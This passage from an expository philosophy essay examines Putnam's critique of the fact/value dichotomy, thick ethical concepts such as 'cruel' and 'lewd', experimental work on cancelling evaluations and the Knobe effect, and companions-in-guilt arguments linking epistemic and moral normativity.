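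When Putnam taught Dewey's work, he found that students often mistook an attack on a dualism for an attack on every distinction related to it. Putnam kept Dewey's contrast between dualisms and distinctions, but disagreed with him about value judgements. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, explains that Dewey wanted to show that value judgements are a kind of factual judgement, which people can test by examining the relations between means, ends and consequences. Dewey wrote that propositions about valuations are special only in the way that propositions about potatoes are. Putnam thought that ethical judgements could be objective without being descriptions.

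### What the history leaves standing

Putnam's history gives good reason to reject the positivists' argument by elimination, because it undermines the premise that every statement that can be true or false is either analytic or factual in their sense. But the dichotomy could still be true even if this argument for it fails. Putnam knew this, and he noted that philosophers had moved on to metaphysical arguments for the dichotomy, such as Bernard Williams's appeal to a completed physics. Someone who believed in the dichotomy only because of the positivists' idea of a fact now needs another reason.

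Carnap also had an argument for the dichotomy that does not rely on sense impressions or on a list of observation terms. In a late reply quoted by Damböck, he argued that two people could agree in all their beliefs, reason perfectly by deductive and inductive standards, and still differ in what he called an optative attitude, roughly, what they want to be the case. This counts against Putnam's claim that for the positivists the conception of the factual "does all the philosophical work". Damböck thinks it very likely that Carnap took much of his view of ethics from his grandfather, Friedrich Wilhelm Dörpfeld, a religious educator who based moral judgements on the feelings of an impartial observer. Carnap's mother read Dörpfeld's book on ethics to her children.

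The positivists also left more room for discussing values than Putnam suggests. Uebel points out that Carnap and Neurath called only *unconditional* value judgements meaningless. They treated "this policy is good for reducing hunger" as an ordinary empirical claim. In a lecture at the Bauhaus, Carnap said that science can and must examine the consequences of people's values and the means to their aims. So Putnam was unfair if he meant that Carnap's view rules out all discussion of ethics. It does rule out further discussion once people agree on all the consequences and still want different things. Since they may then be disagreeing about final goals, Putnam's complaint still matters.

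Bergström, writing about Putnam's earlier books, defends a more modest dichotomy, on which no statement is both factual and evaluative and a version of Hume's Law holds. "Bill Clinton is a good president" looks like a counterexample, since it implies that Clinton is a president, but Bergström classes such mixed statements as evaluative. He leaves open whether evaluative statements can be true or false, and notes that Moore and the later Stevenson both thought they can be. Putnam's history does not refute this version of the dichotomy. But this version also gives us no reason to think that values are beyond rational argument, so it is closer to the distinction Putnam accepted than to the dichotomy he attacked.

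### Does Putnam need separate domains?

Salis, in *Putnam's Alethic Pluralism and the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, argues that Putnam's later theory of truth requires a sharper division between fact and value than he can allow. From the 1990s, Putnam held that truth works differently in different areas of discourse. On Salis's reading, "the frog is on the log" is true if it corresponds to how things are, while "the death penalty is wrong" is true if we have sufficient warrant to assert it. To apply this theory, Putnam must tell factual areas from nonfactual ones, but there are no purely factual areas if facts and values are always entangled.

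Putnam seems to have anticipated this worry, remarking in 2012 that one can reject the dichotomy and still find a use for the distinction between descriptions and evaluations. Salis thinks this is not enough. If the entanglement is deep, Putnam loses the distinction between areas. If it is shallow, he has refuted only the idea that facts and values are two metaphysical substances, which Salis says not even the positivists believed.

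Putnam can answer both halves of this dilemma. The dichotomy he attacked includes the claim that reason cannot support value judgements, and the positivists did believe this about unconditional value judgements. He can therefore deny that claim and still sort statements into areas.

Bergström's paper suggests an answer to the other half. Medical researchers may rely on values like coherence when they decide whether to *accept* that smoking causes cancer. But if smoking causes cancer, it does so because of how our bodies work, not because coherence is valuable. Similarly, values might guide our beliefs about the frog but have nothing to do with where it is. "The frog is on the log" can then be true by correspondence, even though the people who believe it have values.

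This reply limits what Putnam could mean by his 1981 claim that a being with no values would have no facts either. He could no longer mean that the facts themselves depend on values. He would also have to explain what makes "the guard was cruel" true, since it seems to belong to both areas. But a theory of truth can still account for the clear cases at either end when the cases in the middle are difficult.

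### Moral disagreement

Faerna accepts that facts and values are entangled but thinks Putnam's history leaves out the main reason the dichotomy appealed to people, which is that moral disagreements can seem impossible to resolve. Stevenson tried to explain this by separating disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. He thought moral disputes usually involve both, so evidence often helps. But two people might agree on every relevant fact and still have opposed attitudes, and then they could only try to resolve the dispute by persuasion.

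In *Disentangling Facts and Values*, Dall'Agnol (2013) uses a real case to argue that we need to distinguish facts from values. A baby born at 23 weeks developed a disease that destroyed her bowel tissue, and her doctors saw no possibility that she would survive. Her parents, Christians who wanted her kept alive, agreed to palliative care but then discovered that the hospital had stopped feeding her. The hospital's ethics committee refused to transfer her for a second opinion, so the parents went to court, but the baby died the night before the hearing. Dall'Agnol thinks the two sides agreed about the facts and disagreed about values.

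It isn't clear that they agreed about the facts, because the parents were hoping for a miracle. But we can imagine parents who expect their baby to die and still think the hospital must feed her. Putnam can call this a disagreement about values, since he accepts the distinction between facts and values. Dall'Agnol concedes that there is little to worry about if Putnam denies only the dichotomy.

Persistent disagreement in such a dispute does not show that nobody is mistaken. Rosiak-Zięba reports that Putnam had earlier used history as an example of a discipline that does not meet the standards of agreement and method people demand of ethics. Putnam also borrowed the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's point that we can deny that any ethical dispute is beyond the reach of reason without promising to resolve them all. There may always be more to say, as when the doctors ask whether the parents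 think people must prolong life in every case, or the parents ask what harm a second opinion would do.

Faerna does not think this is enough. Putnam said we can justify standards like simplicity only by looking through "the lenses of those very values", and Faerna assumes Putnam would say the same about ethical standards. If the parents and doctors look through different lenses and one side eventually changes its mind, it is hard to tell whether reasoning or mere persuasion changed it.

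Carnap's two people, who share all their beliefs and reason perfectly but want different things, raise the same problem in a purer form. A similar pair could disagree about a fact. They have seen all the same sunrises and accept the same deductive logic, but one of them expects the sun not to rise tomorrow. Carnap would say that one of them has broken the standards of *inductive* reasoning. So to show that neither of the original two is mistaken, he must assume that no further standards of reasoning apply to what people want. Putnam would deny this, but he would then have to say what the further standards are, and the history of the idea of a fact does not supply them.

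## Words that describe and evaluate at once

When we call a guard cruel, we say something about how he behaved and also condemn him. "Cruel", "rude" and "brave" are thick concepts, which seem to describe and evaluate at once. To call a remark rude is to criticise it, but not every bad remark is rude, and a brave act has to involve some danger to the person who does it. Thin concepts such as "good", "bad" and "ought" evaluate with little or no description. If we hear only that the guard did something bad, we don't know whether he beat a prisoner or fell asleep on duty.

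Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts such as bravery. He thought that the world guides our use of these concepts, because whether an act was brave depends on what happened. He also thought that they guide action, because the fact that an act would be brave often gives someone a reason to do it.

The existence of thick concepts does not by itself refute the fact/value dichotomy, because a defender can say that "cruel" has two components, just as "bachelor" combines being a man with being unmarried. On this view, "The guard was cruel" describes what the guard did and condemns it, and only the description can be true. Philippa Foot tried to show that the condemnation follows from the description. Putnam and others argued that "cruel" has no separate descriptive component.

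### Foot on rudeness

Suppose a guest's remark "causes offence by indicating lack of respect". Foot thought that anyone who accepts this but denies the remark was rude contradicts himself. Yet "rude" expresses condemnation, much as "bad" does. So a plain fact about the remark seems to entail an evaluation of it, and Hume's Law seems to fail for thick concepts even if it holds for "ought".

Hare replied that arguments of the same form would force people to accept attitudes they reject. He used ethnic slurs as his examples. Slurs may not work in the same way as thick words, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of his reply with "lewd":

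- This dance is an overt sexual display.
- So this dance is lewd.
- So this dance is bad in a certain way.

If both steps are valid, anyone who admits that the dance is a sexual display must also think there is something bad about it. But plenty of people admit that it is a sexual display and deny that there is anything bad about it, without contradicting themselves.

Foot could defend the step from "sexual display" to "lewd". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* repeats her example of someone who dislikes the word "prune" and always says "dried plum". That person still eats prunes. Similarly, the dance might be lewd even though its admirers would never use the word. But then the step from "lewd" to "bad" must be invalid, and "rude" would not imply "bad" either. If "rude" does imply "bad", then someone who sees nothing wrong with offending pompous people can accept Foot's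 fact about the remark and deny that it was rude.

Foot therefore has the same problem with "rude" that Searle had with "promise". She needs a single meaning of the word that follows from the facts and also implies that something is bad, and the dance example gives us good reason to doubt that any word has such a meaning.

### The disentangling argument

Foot assumed that we can say in neutral terms what makes a remark rude. Putnam denied that we can do this for words like "cruel". He credited the idea to the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, and John McDowell gave the best-known version of the argument in 1981. Applied to "cruel", it goes as follows:

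1. If "cruel" has separate descriptive and evaluative components, then the descriptive component picks out exactly the acts that are cruel.
2. If so, someone who grasped only the descriptive component could tell which acts are cruel, even in new cases, without understanding why anyone condemns them.
3. Nobody could do this.
4. So "cruel" does not have separate descriptive and evaluative components.

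In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, Putnam supported the third premise by considering the most obvious candidate for a neutral description of cruelty, that cruel acts cause great suffering. Before anaesthetics, every operation caused great pain, but the surgeons were not usually being cruel. Putnam also thought that someone who leads a gifted young person into a life of debauchery to stop them from fulfilling their talent could be extremely cruel, even if the victim never felt any obvious pain.

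We could exclude the surgeon by adding to the description that a cruel act does not benefit the victim, and include the ruined talent by replacing "suffering" with "harm", but the description would no longer be neutral, because benefits are good for people and harms are bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives similar examples from Margaret Little. People can be cruel by kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt or forgetting to put a friend on the guest list for a party, but a doctor who causes pain by putting a needle into a patient's spine is not being cruel. Little thought we could not say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

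McDowell imagined an outsider to a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue. Suppose an anthropologist wants to learn what the members of a village call "lewd", but has no idea why anyone would disapprove of sexual display. McDowell claimed that a list of all the dances and jokes they have called lewd so far would not enable her to classify the next joke. Williams added that she has to enter into the villagers' values in imagination, though she need not share them.

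However, a neutral description may exist even if nobody can state it. We may be unable to say what the pains of all creatures have in common without using the word "pain", but that doesn't make "pain" an evaluative word. All cruel acts might also share a neutral property that people haven't discovered yet, just as people once didn't know that water is H2O. An outsider who knew about this property could then use it to identify cruel acts. To rule this out, McDowell needs the stronger claim, which philosophers call shapelessness, that no neutral similarity of any kind unites cruel acts.

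Putnam's two cases refute only one proposed description of cruelty, so they cannot establish shapelessness. But they provide some evidence for it because, while with "pain" we run out of words, each time we improve the description of cruelty we seem to need another word for what is good or bad for people.

### Hare's components and Millgram's stars

Hare thought that every thick word has a descriptive meaning and an evaluative one, and that the descriptive meaning is more firmly attached. If admirers of free markets began to use "selfish" as a compliment, we would still understand them, but if they used it for people who give their money away, we would think they had misunderstood the word. With "good", the evaluative meaning is more firmly attached. We can understand someone who calls the torture of his enemies good, but not someone who uses "good" to condemn things.

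Hare admitted that English has no neutral word for what brave people do. But he thought we could invent one, or say "courageous" in a special tone of voice to show that we aren't praising anyone. Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, turned this into a general technique. For any thick concept, we can introduce a "starred" concept that keeps the description and drops the evaluation. Calling an act cruel* describes it just as "cruel" does, without condemning it.

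An obvious objection is that nobody could understand "cruel*" without already understanding "cruel". Millgram replies that "cruel*" may depend on "cruel" only for its origin. "Debugging" comes from "bug", but a new programmer can learn to debug without thinking about insects. But it is hard to see how anyone could understand "hat-rack" without knowing what a hat is. Millgram thinks that anyone who says "cruel*" is like "hat-rack" needs to give an argument for it.

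Millgram looked for this argument in the work of Williams, McDowell, Putnam and Murdoch, and concluded that none of them had made it. Williams relied on the idea that people need to share an evaluative perspective, at least in imagination, to use a thick concept. Millgram answered that people also need a liver to perceive any facts, and this doesn't cast doubt on the distinction between facts and livers. In Murdoch's main example, a woman comes to see her daughter-in-law as delightfully youthful instead of tiresomely juvenile. Millgram thought this suggests, if anything, that the two phrases share a description and differ in their evaluation.

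Millgram also considers Putnam's "super-Benthamites", imaginary people whose values are so different from ours that they describe human situations in different terms. Putnam claimed that we and they would disagree even about the facts. Millgram replies that we might just pay attention to different facts. Putnam's stronger conclusion depended on his view at the time that truth is a kind of idealised rational acceptability. Anyone who accepts that view has a reason to reject the dichotomy that doesn't depend on thick concepts.

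The charge that nobody had made the argument goes too far. Millgram discusses McDowell's papers from 1978 and 1979, but not his 1981 paper, which contains the argument about the outsider. That argument also reveals a weakness in the starring technique. Adding a star to "cruel" removes the condemnation, but it gives us no way to decide whether the surgeon was cruel*. If we have to ask whether the pain was worth causing, we still need to evaluate the operation to apply "cruel*", even though the word no longer expresses disapproval.

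If Hare is right that a neutral description picks out the same acts as "cruel", thick concepts leave the dichotomy as it was. Millgram also suggests an analysis that doesn't require such a description. "Delicious" might combine being a certain kind of food with the speaker's liking it. These two components are still separate, even though we couldn't predict what someone will call delicious from the descriptive one alone, because it covers plenty of food that isn't delicious.

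### When evaluation helps decide the case

In 2009, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka applied a similar idea to ethical concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they analyze courage roughly as follows. An act is courageous if a person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, and this makes any such act good. The analysis uses only descriptive words and thin evaluative words like "good". But to tell whether a man who runs into a burning house is brave, we need to know whether he went in for something worth the danger, such as a child.

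They analysed "distributively just" differently, as meaning that a distribution is good and has certain properties that make any distribution with them good. These properties have to concern how things are shared out, but the definition leaves open which ones. So someone who thinks people should get equal shares and someone who thinks they should get what they need can use the same concept.

We could analyse "cruel" along these lines, so that a cruel act is one that is bad because of the way it hurts or harms someone. The surgeon's operation hurts the patient but is not bad for that reason, so it isn't cruel.

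Elstein and Hurka can therefore agree with McDowell that an outsider who ignores values would make mistakes, but they reject his first premise. The descriptive component of "courageous" does not pick out exactly the courageous acts, because the evaluative component helps determine which acts are courageous. So McDowell's argument does not show that the components are inseparable.

If Elstein and Hurka are right, every component of "cruel" may well be either descriptive or evaluative. But that would support only part of the dichotomy, because its defenders also think that evaluations cannot be objectively true. If the guard's cruelty depends partly on whether what he did was bad, and there is no truth about whether it was bad, it is hard to see how it could simply be true that he was cruel.

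Some defenders of the dichotomy might accept this. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer treated words like "hideous" and "virtue" as purely evaluative. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if we extended his view to all thick words, there would be no fact about whether someone committed murder. Putnam's historian, who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion, would not be stating a fact either. She could write instead that the king was cruel by his subjects' standards, but that would state a fact about the subjects without saying that he was cruel.

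So the disentangling argument makes it difficult to hold together that "the guard was cruel" states a fact, that evaluation helps settle whether he was cruel, and that evaluations are never true. Someone who accepts that evaluations can be true does not face this difficulty, even if they think thick concepts have separate components.

Philosophers who think the descriptive and evaluative components are inseparable need another way to explain how "brutal" relates to "bad". Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare it to the relation between "red" and "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but we can't define it as being coloured plus some further feature other than redness. In the same way, brutality might be a way of being bad. The comparison has problems, because nothing can be red and yellow all over, but an act can be both brutal and selfish. Also, a red thing is always coloured, whereas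 many philosophers think rudeness is sometimes neutral or even called for.

### Whether "lewd" means something bad

Hare, McDowell, and Elstein and Hurka all assume that evaluation is part of what thick words mean. Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts, disagrees. He thinks people convey an evaluation when they use words like "lewd" and "chaste", but that the evaluation is not part of the words' meaning.

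His evidence comes from people who see nothing good about sexual restraint. They don't like to say "Isolde is chaste", which is what we would expect if "chaste" meant something good. But they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" Neither the denial nor the question implies that Isolde is chaste, so if approval were just part of the meaning of "chaste", neither should imply approval of her. In the same way, "Tristan isn't a bachelor" does not imply that Tristan is unmarried. The approval behaves more like a background assumption, such as the one made by someone who says "I don't regret joining the party", who seems to take it for granted that he joined.

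People can sometimes use such words without the evaluation, too. Someone might complain that this year's carnival was fun but not lewd, and hope that it will be lewd next year. If "lewd" meant "bad because sexually explicit", this hope would be odd.

Väyrynen explains these examples by what speakers know about one another. Most people who use the word "chaste" approve of sexual restraint, and everyone knows this. So listeners assume a speaker approves of it unless someone raises the question. Väyrynen calls this approval "not at issue" because it isn't normally the point of the remark.

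Brent Kyle has defended the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. On his account, critics of chastity avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" because it may suggest that she is unchaste, a word they also avoid, just as "He isn't happy" often suggests that he is unhappy. And if they think that nothing is good in the way "chaste" implies, they won't ask whether Isolde is chaste, because they don't think anybody could be. Kyle's explanation is possible, but he needs separate accounts of the denial and the question, while Väyrynen can explain both in the same way. Kyle also needs another explanation for the carnival.

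If Väyrynen is right, "cruel" is a descriptive word that people normally use to condemn, so we can't use it to refute the dichotomy. He can accept that no neutral phrase covers exactly the cruel acts, since many descriptive words have no exact equivalent either. Whether an injury counts as painful, for example, may depend on how we weigh the pain's intensity against its duration.

But his view concerns only the evaluation of the act as a whole. He can allow that the description itself also contains evaluations, such as a judgment about which goods are worth a risk. Even if "courageous" does not mean anything good, we might still need to know what is worth a risk to say who was courageous. A defender of the dichotomy would have to explain away these evaluations as well.

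### Can speakers cancel the evaluation?

Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, used a standard test from the philosophy of language to see whether ordinary speakers can take back the evaluation in a thick word. If someone says that Zoe ate some of the cookies, we usually assume she left a few. But the speaker can add, without contradicting himself, that he didn't mean this. The assumption is a *conversational implicature*, something that listeners infer from his use of "some". In contrast, a person who says that something is a couch but not furniture does contradict herself, because being furniture is part of what "couch" means.

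Willemsen and Reuter recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of 779, after excluding those who failed a training round on the word "contradict". Each participant read one type of sentence. Some read sentences like "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". Others read sentences about Amy's behaviour or with positive words such as "friendly". The comparison groups read sentences about things such as cookies or a couch. Participants then rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

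| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An implicature that depends on the particular situation | 2.70 |
| An implicature that holds in most situations, as with "some" | 3.04 |
| A positive evaluation of someone's behaviour | 5.98 |
| A positive evaluation of someone's character | 6.22 |
| A negative evaluation of someone's character | 7.21 |
| A negative evaluation of someone's behaviour | 7.29 |
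| Part of a word's meaning, as with "couch" | 7.33 |

The ratings for thick words were much closer to those for meaning than to those for implicature. This is strong evidence against the simple theory that evaluation is a conversational implicature. "Cruel" scored 8.05 for behaviour, higher than one of the sentences in the meaning group, about a lake, which scored 6.10.

Willemsen and Reuter concluded that their results favour the view that evaluation is part of the meaning. Väyrynen disagrees, because he never claimed that speakers can take back the evaluation directly. His examples, such as the hope for a lewd carnival, suspend it in less direct ways that the experiment did not test. Willemsen and Reuter also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, such as "chaste", because many people reject the values behind them, but Väyrynen's case depends mainly on those words.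 The results also can't settle whether the descriptive and evaluative components are separable, since people on both sides of that dispute think that evaluation is part of the meaning.

Participants in the experiment were also more willing to let speakers take back praise than criticism. "Honest" scored only 5.12 for behaviour. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people may easily think of cases where honesty goes wrong, or may be stricter with speakers who insult someone and then deny it. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation Social Expectations and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, argue that positive words also have a weaker use, in which a speaker can convincingly claim to be neutral. But *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), which examined thick words in English, Dutch and Italian, found no reliable difference between positive and negative ones,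 so the difference may not hold generally.

The 2026 study also compared thick words with descriptive words that people find equally pleasant or unpleasant. It used the cancellation test and other measures, including which words people associate with each other. The thick words still behaved differently from the descriptive ones. This suggests that "courageous" is not just a descriptive word with nice associations. Väyrynen could accept that too, because he thinks speakers share specific assumptions about how people use thick words.

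### The chairman and the environment

Evaluation may also affect words that don't look evaluative, such as "intentionally". In 2003, Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In one story, the chairman learns that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. The other story is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he helped it intentionally.

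Researchers have found the same pattern many times. In 2025, *The Dual Process model* called it highly robust because it appears across scenarios, age groups and personalities. *Moral judgment as information processing* reports that it extends beyond the word "intentionally". People are also more likely to say that the chairman *knew* about the harm than that he knew about the help, although he was told about the effect in both stories.

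Researchers agree less about the cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* used behavioural and neural evidence to argue that emotion leads people to call the harm intentional, while beliefs about what is statistically normal lead them to deny that the help was intentional. But *Cold Side-Effect Effect* found that emotion does not explain the influence of moral considerations.

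The word "intentionally" may itself be slightly thick, so that applying it partly involves judging whether the person did something bad. Or people may want to blame the chairman and stretch a descriptive word to do it. Knobe's percentages are consistent with both interpretations. *How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts* argues more generally that findings about how people apply such concepts do not settle philosophical questions about them.

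The chairman is also an easier case for the dichotomy than the cruel guard. In both stories, we can say in neutral terms that he foresaw the effect, did not aim at it and went ahead for the money, and this fully describes his state of mind. Nobody has described cruelty as fully in neutral terms. So Knobe's results show that moral judgement influences how people describe one another, but not that we have to use morally loaded words to do so.

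### Inseparable but objectionable

If Putnam was right that nobody can separate the description in "cruel" from the evaluation, the same could be true of "lewd", "chaste" and "honourable". Duellists used "honourable" for men who would rather risk being shot than leave an insult unanswered. An outsider might have to imagine holding the duellists' values to predict whom they would call honourable. She could do this very well and still think that nobody should live by those values.

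Simon Blackburn worried that we could not criticise a concept in this way if its description and evaluation were inseparable. His example was "cute", which he thought people use to admire women for looking childlike and unthreatening. He thought we could object to this only if we could separate the look from the admiration. But we can say that "cute" involves looking childlike without claiming that this is all it describes. We can then argue that looking childlike is no reason to admire a grown woman.

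A concept that both describes and evaluates may express values that people ought to reject, even when they apply it correctly. Someone whose final goal is to live honourably, in the duellists' sense, might be right that accepting a challenge is the honourable thing to do. He would still need a reason to want to be honourable in that sense, and the fact that the word both describes and praises does not give him one.

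## Values in the choice of scientific theories

When two theories fit the same observations, scientists may prefer the one that is simpler, more plausible, or more coherent with what they already believe. Philosophers call standards like these epistemic values. Putnam counted them as values because they are standards for what scientists *ought* to believe, though not for how to treat other people. He argued that science can't do without them. If he was right, anyone who thinks that value judgements can't be objectively correct has to say the same about the judgement that one theory is better supported than another.

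Putnam's favourite example was the choice between Einstein's theory of gravity and a rival that the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. According to Putnam, both theories agreed with special relativity, predicted that gravity bends light and gave the right orbits for Mercury and the Moon. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that would decide between them.

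Several philosophers hoped to replace such judgements with a rule. Karl Popper's rule was to test every theory that makes risky predictions and keep the ones that survive. But nobody has time to test them all, and the scientist Jacob Bronowski told Popper that he would realize this if he received as many crazy theories as Bronowski did. When a theory conflicts with an experiment, scientists sometimes give up the theory and sometimes decide that the experiment went wrong, and they can't use Popper's rule to decide which to do. Carnap looked for an algorithm that would calculate how well the evidence supports a hypothesis, but the algorithms he found only worked for simple problems, such as estimating the share of red balls in an urn from a sample.

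### Checking the standards against the truth

Someone might reply that simplicity and coherence are just reliable signs of truth. If simple theories have usually turned out to be true, preferring them is like trusting a good thermometer and involves no value judgement.

Putnam took his answer from the philosopher Roderick Firth. To find out how often simple theories are true, we need a list of true theories, and we can only draw one up by using standards like simplicity and coherence. Even the claim that scientists have made better predictions than religious authorities depends on historical records, and we rely on our sense of what is plausible when we trust some of these records and dismiss others as myths.

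Putnam made a related objection to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the person reached it by a method likely to produce true beliefs. Einstein said he arrived at general relativity by looking for the simplest theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity over very small regions. So few theories have come from this method that it makes little sense to ask what proportion of them are true.

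Putnam admitted that this makes the defence of epistemic values circular, but he thought it was "still justification enough for most of us". The obvious worry is that people who trust an oracle could defend it in the same way, by asking it whether it is reliable. However, people can use one epistemic value to correct another. Astronomers long thought that planets must move in circles, partly because circles seemed simplest, and Kepler gave this up because no arrangement of circles fitted the observations of Mars well enough. He used one of his own standards, fit with observation, to correct another, simplicity. People also revise ethical standards in this way, so having to use some ethical standards to assess the rest is no special objection to ethics.

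### From epistemic to ethical objectivity

Putnam's point leads to an argument about values in general:

1. Judgements about which beliefs are justified are normative.
2. If normative judgements could not be objectively correct, no belief would be objectively better justified than any other.
3. Some beliefs are objectively better justified than others.
4. So normative judgements can be objectively correct.

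The third premise is hard to give up, because anyone who denies it has to say that their denial is no better justified than the opposite view.

Ethical judgements could still fail to be objective for some reason other than being normative. Putnam thought that the usual reasons for denying their objectivity would count against epistemic values too. We have no sense organ for detecting either goodness or simplicity, and cultures disagree about what is plausible as well as about what is right.

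Terence Cuneo developed this comparison in *The Normative Web* (2007). He argued that if there are no moral facts, such as the fact that an act was unjust, then there are no epistemic facts, such as the fact that a belief is irrational. But there are epistemic facts, so there are moral facts too. To support the first step, he went through six features that lead people to doubt that moral facts exist:

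- They depend on ordinary facts.
- They are supposed to motivate people.
- They give people reasons whatever those people want.
- They don't fit easily into a scientific picture of the world.
- They don't seem to explain much.
- People disagree about them endlessly.

Cuneo argued that epistemic facts share all six features. James Lenman, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2008), suggested that readers are most likely to doubt this about motivation and disagreement. Cuneo's answer to the doubt about disagreement was that moral questions are bound up with questions about human nature and religion. People who disagree about whether God forbids something will probably also disagree about whether there is good evidence for God.

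Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends morality by showing that something we can't give up faces the same objections. Its main opponents are moral error theorists. They hold that moral judgements imply that people have certain reasons regardless of what they want, but that no such reasons exist.

### Reasons for people who want the truth

One reply to the argument is that epistemic reasons depend on a goal. Quine described the theory of knowledge as the technology of truth-seeking, and David Papineau compares epistemic standards with the rules for playing chess well. You ought to move your queen if you want to win, but you may have no reason to play chess. Similarly, you ought to follow the evidence if you want true beliefs.

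Lenman illustrates this with a book about how to catch fish. Intelligent cows read it and admire its accuracy, but they have no use for it because they are vegetarians. Intelligent seals learn from the same book what they ought to do. Lenman thinks facts about evidence are like the facts in this book, and that they matter to us because we all have an interest in getting things right.

Cuneo replied that evidence can justify a belief that frustrates the believer's goals. Suppose a man wants to always believe the worst of you. He then sees you rescue some children from a fire and can't help concluding that you are brave. His belief is justified, even though he wanted to avoid it.

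This example shows that what the evidence supports doesn't depend on what the man wants. It is less clear that he has a reason to *care* about the evidence. Hilary Kornblith pointed out that almost everyone has such a reason, because whatever we want, we need true beliefs to get it. But that reason depends on the man's other goals, and Cuneo wanted one that would hold whatever his goals were.

*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) objects that even goal-dependent reasons involve something normative. Suppose you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow, and reading the textbook tonight would help, but you watch television instead. If your reason to read is only your desire plus the fact that reading would help, we can explain your choice by saying that you wanted to watch television more, or that you didn't appreciate how useful the book was. Neither explanation says that you were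 irrational. To criticise you for ignoring the means to your own goal, we need to say that the goal *counts in favour* of reading. An error theorist who relies on goals therefore still has to explain this relation, or give up criticising people's choice of means as well.

### Reasons as facts about evidence

Another reply is that epistemic facts are just facts about what is probable, and that no similar account works for moral facts. Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, defends this with a test adapted from Moore. Suppose that pleasure, and only pleasure, is good in itself. Someone might know that a bully enjoys his victim's pain and still deny that this enjoyment is good in itself. He would be wrong, but he doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "good". Now suppose that Sally sees wet streets and agrees that, given everything she knows, it very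 probably rained, but denies that it would be reasonable for her to believe that it did. She sounds as if she doesn't understand what she is saying. So "reasonable to believe" may just mean "probable given your evidence", whereas "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". Heathwood says he doesn't welcome this result, because he believes in irreducible moral facts and it deprives him of an argument for them.

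Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou answered Heathwood in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*. They imagine that you walk into a room and see what looks like a table but is a realistic painting. A small sign by the door says so, but you don't notice it. They think it is reasonable for you to believe there is a table, even though the available evidence is against it. Perhaps only the evidence you *ought* to take into account is relevant, but then the definition of "reasonable" contains an "ought". Heathwood replies that a sign you never noticed isn't part of your evidence.

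His reply deals with the sign, but the word "probable" is a bigger problem. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* points out that the relevant probability may be the confidence that a *reasonable* person would have. This is easy to overlook with Sally's wet streets, because we know how often rain makes streets wet, but much harder to overlook with Einstein and Whitehead. To say that the evidence of the 1920s made Einstein's theory more probable, physicists had to judge how much its simplicity counted, and Carnap never found a formula for this. So Heathwood's definition may be correct without making epistemic facts independent of epistemic values.

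Christopher Cowie thinks that the companions-in-guilt argument fails whether or not reasons are the same thing as evidence. In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), he imagines a departure board which shows that a train leaves at 08:25. If a reason to believe something is more than evidence for it, an error theorist can accept that the board is evidence about the train but deny that there are any such reasons. She can also point out that someone might have excellent evidence about something useless, such as the number of tiles in the station roof, and it isn't obvious that this counts in favour of *believing* anything about the tiles. If a reason to believe something is just evidence for it, epistemic reasons reduce to evidence, but Cowie thinks that moral reasons don't reduce to anything comparable.

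Cowie's dilemma depends on the assumption that we can describe evidence without normative terms. He considers the objection that probabilities are as mysterious as values, and replies that science clearly needs probabilities. Science does need them, but the probability that a radium atom will decay this year is not obviously the same kind of thing as the probability that Einstein was right. If the second kind depends on what it is reasonable to think, the error theorist can't keep the evidence while rejecting everything normative.

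Olson (2018), in *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory*, also denies that we must accept or reject moral and epistemic reasons together. He suggests that we can explain epistemic reasons by the function of beliefs, which is to give people largely correct information that helps them navigate and explain the world. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* replies that morality might have a function too. David Copp, for example, thinks that moral codes help people cope with the problems of living together. If a function is enough to give us epistemic reasons, it might also be enough to give us moral ones, though these would be less mysterious than the reasons error theorists reject.

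Bart Streumer accepts that there are no normative reasons, including reasons to believe his own theory. He argues that nobody can fully believe the theory, because nobody can believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it. But a student convinced by a lecture on scepticism that she has no reason for any of her beliefs would presumably still believe that the bus stop is round the corner.

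Khuramy and Schulz (2025), in *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, have since sided with the error theorists. Other philosophers have applied the argument to prudential reasons, which concern a person's own good. They claim that if there are no moral facts, then for the same reasons no outcome is better or worse for anyone. An error theorist can answer that what is good for a person depends on what that person wants. *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory* rejects three versions of the argument, and Jesse Hambly returned to it in 2026.

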